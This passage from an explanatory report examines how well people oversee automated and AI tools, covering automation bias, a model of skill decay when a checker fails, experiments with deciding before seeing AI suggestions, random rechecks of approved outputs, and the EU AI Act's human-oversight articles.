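De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had information besides the tool's score. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records even when the tool had counted it as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to assess cases before the tool existed. All of this made their judgement more independent of the score. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they can't show how much each one contributed, or whether staff trained after the tool arrived would do as well.

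Unlike a planted test, the study doesn't give a catch rate, because many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a worker can have a good reason to depart from a correct score, such as something the caller said. It also doesn't show that workers knew the scores were faulty. They may have judged the cases for themselves, which protected families from some of the errors but didn't necessarily alert the county to the fault.

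### How a better checker can weaken the backup

The Allegheny workers could draw on skills they had before the tool was introduced. Gan and Gan's model shows why an organisation might let such skills decline, even if it foresees the decline and bears the full cost of every missed error. In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that occasionally stops working.

In the model, evidence from people and from the checker adds up. If *K* is the staff's trained skill and *G* the strength of the checker, and staff reject 5% of good work, then:

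share of errors detected = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*. The value 0.25 stands for what people can detect without special training. *G* falls to zero when the checker fails.

In each period, staff lose 15% of their skill and gain whatever practice and training add. Practice and training both cost money, so the organisation compares their cost with the errors they would prevent.

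For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 10 percentage points with the weakest checker in the illustration (*G* = 2.25). With the best checker (*G* = 16), it raises detection by about 0.2 percentage points, because that checker already finds nearly everything.

When the checker fails, the organisation starts training again, but the benefit arrives only in the next period. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails:

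| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length. In the model, the checker is out of action 20% of the time in the long run, and once it fails, it has an 88% chance of still being down in the next period. The 21.5% is a worst case because it comes after staff have gone a long time without practice.

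The main assumption is that the checker replaces some of what human skill provides. If a tool makes expertise more valuable, for example by pointing out problems that only an expert can solve, a better tool could give the organisation a reason to train more. The result also depends on skill fading without practice, which the Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with but does not prove. Gan and Gan also assume that staff know when the checker has failed, unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty.

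The best checker is still better on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation that has it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that cares only about the average would choose the better checker and accept the weak backup. One that can't accept so many missed errors during a failure has to set a minimum catch rate for those periods. In the illustration, guaranteeing at least 50% detection would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker.

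When the checker fails, staff can also compensate by becoming more suspicious. If those with the best checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. The organisation could also stop the work until the checker is back.

If training takes longer to help, the organisation needs a reserve of skill, which a promise to retrain staff after a failure doesn't provide. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level.

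A planted-error test should therefore include some sessions with the tool switched off. Gan and Gan also suggest running the tool alone on the same cases. In their model, the squares of the *d′* scores add up, so if people score 1.65 alone and the tool scores 2.50 alone, together they should score √(1.65² + 2.50²), or about 3.0. A lower score would mean that people and the tool rely on some of the same evidence, or that people don't use the tool's evidence well, perhaps because they defer to it when it is wrong.

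### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People can't copy an answer they haven't seen, so one way to protect their judgement is to make them decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods online. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

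Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group worked without AI. When the AI was wrong, they chose which ingredient to remove as follows:

| How people saw the suggestion | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 64% | 8% |
| After deciding, asking or waiting | 48% | 27% |
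| Never | Not applicable | 49% |

The three methods reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. People who had no AI still did much better on these questions. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the three methods did not significantly change accuracy compared with showing the suggestion at once. Results also did not differ significantly among the three methods, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

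It is uncertain whether this carries over to professionals, who know their field and have more at stake than a member of the public choosing ingredients. Preventing each error also takes more waiting time as tools improve. If the effect were the same for a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, a 30-second wait would take 8.3 hours per 1,000 decisions and stop people from following 1.6 wrong suggestions. That is worth the time for a cancer diagnosis but not for an internal note.

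A study of medical students suggests that people who write their own draft before seeing an AI's can still lose good parts of it when they revise. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), 47 first-year students at Yale wrote a clinical note about a practice patient, then saw an AI scribe's note and revised their own. Trained raters scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which. The scores hardly changed, except for the main complaint. Fully acceptable descriptions of it fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven.

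This is probably because only eight of the AI's 47 notes mentioned in this part how long the symptoms had lasted, and some students shortened their own versions to match. Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the rest of the notes, but no students started from the AI's draft for comparison.

Writing every note twice would use up the time a scribe is meant to save. Writing a short list of decisions, or a full note for only a few patients a week, would take less time, but neither study tested a shortened version.

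### Random samples, unaided work and protected time

Rechecking a random sample of approved outputs can measure how well reviewers find the tool's own errors rather than planted ones. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 outputs, find 60 errors and approve the other 940. A second person rechecks 200 of the approved outputs, chosen at random, against the original sources and finds four errors. At that rate of 2%, the 940 approved outputs probably contain about 19 errors, so the reviewers caught about 60 of 79 errors, or 76%. Because the sample contained only four errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 89%.

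The sample has to be random, because people who recheck only suspicious outputs will again miss errors that look plausible. The second checker also needs independent evidence, and any errors they miss will make the first check look better than it was. At ten minutes each, 200 rechecks take 33 hours, so the method is slow when errors are rare. Rechecking is a sound way to find out how well a check works, but none of the studies here tests whether expecting a recheck makes people more careful.

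Scheduled work without the tool gives people practice and shows whether they can still do the job. Airline pilots must complete a minimum number of landings, and reactor operators a minimum number of shifts. These rules show that an organisation can enforce a minimum, but not that the minimum is enough. Gan and Gan suggest requiring enough practice to maintain a set catch rate. They also suggest testing people regularly without the tool and supervising those who fall below the standard until they meet it again.

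The evidence that such practice preserves skill is mostly indirect, like the link between airline pilots' recent practice and how well they fly by hand. Gan and Gan propose introducing a tool to different teams in random order, randomly choosing which teams get extra training, and regularly testing all the teams without the tool. This could separate the effects of the tool and the training from changes that affect everyone. Until someone runs such a study, an organisation has to find out for itself how much practice its staff need. Practising without the tool means giving up the time it would have saved, and the tests also take time.

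People also need time to check. In Allegheny County, workers had time to look at a family's records, and De-Arteaga's team thinks this helped, although it did not test the idea. If someone has 30 outputs to check each week and a proper check takes ten minutes, their manager has to set aside five hours a week. Without that time, a rule that every output must be checked will mostly produce quick approvals.

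Protected time lets people check but doesn't ensure that they do. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for reviewing research literature, which stops at fixed points until a person approves the AI's work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Participants may not act as they said they would, and some of the summaries may have deserved trust. But the answers suggest that an organisation should judge protected time by the errors people find during it, not by whether they waited or clicked to approve.

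### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon require some organisations to provide human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Gan and Gan summarise Article 14 as requiring companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

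These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The two articles cover several conditions for a useful check, since an overseer without authority can't stop a bad decision and one without training may not recognise it. But knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would be competent when an automated component is down.

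A hospital could therefore appoint a qualified doctor to oversee an AI system, train her and give her the power to overrule it, and still not know whether she catches 85% of the system's errors or 30%. To find out, the hospital would have to give her cases whose right answers it already knows.
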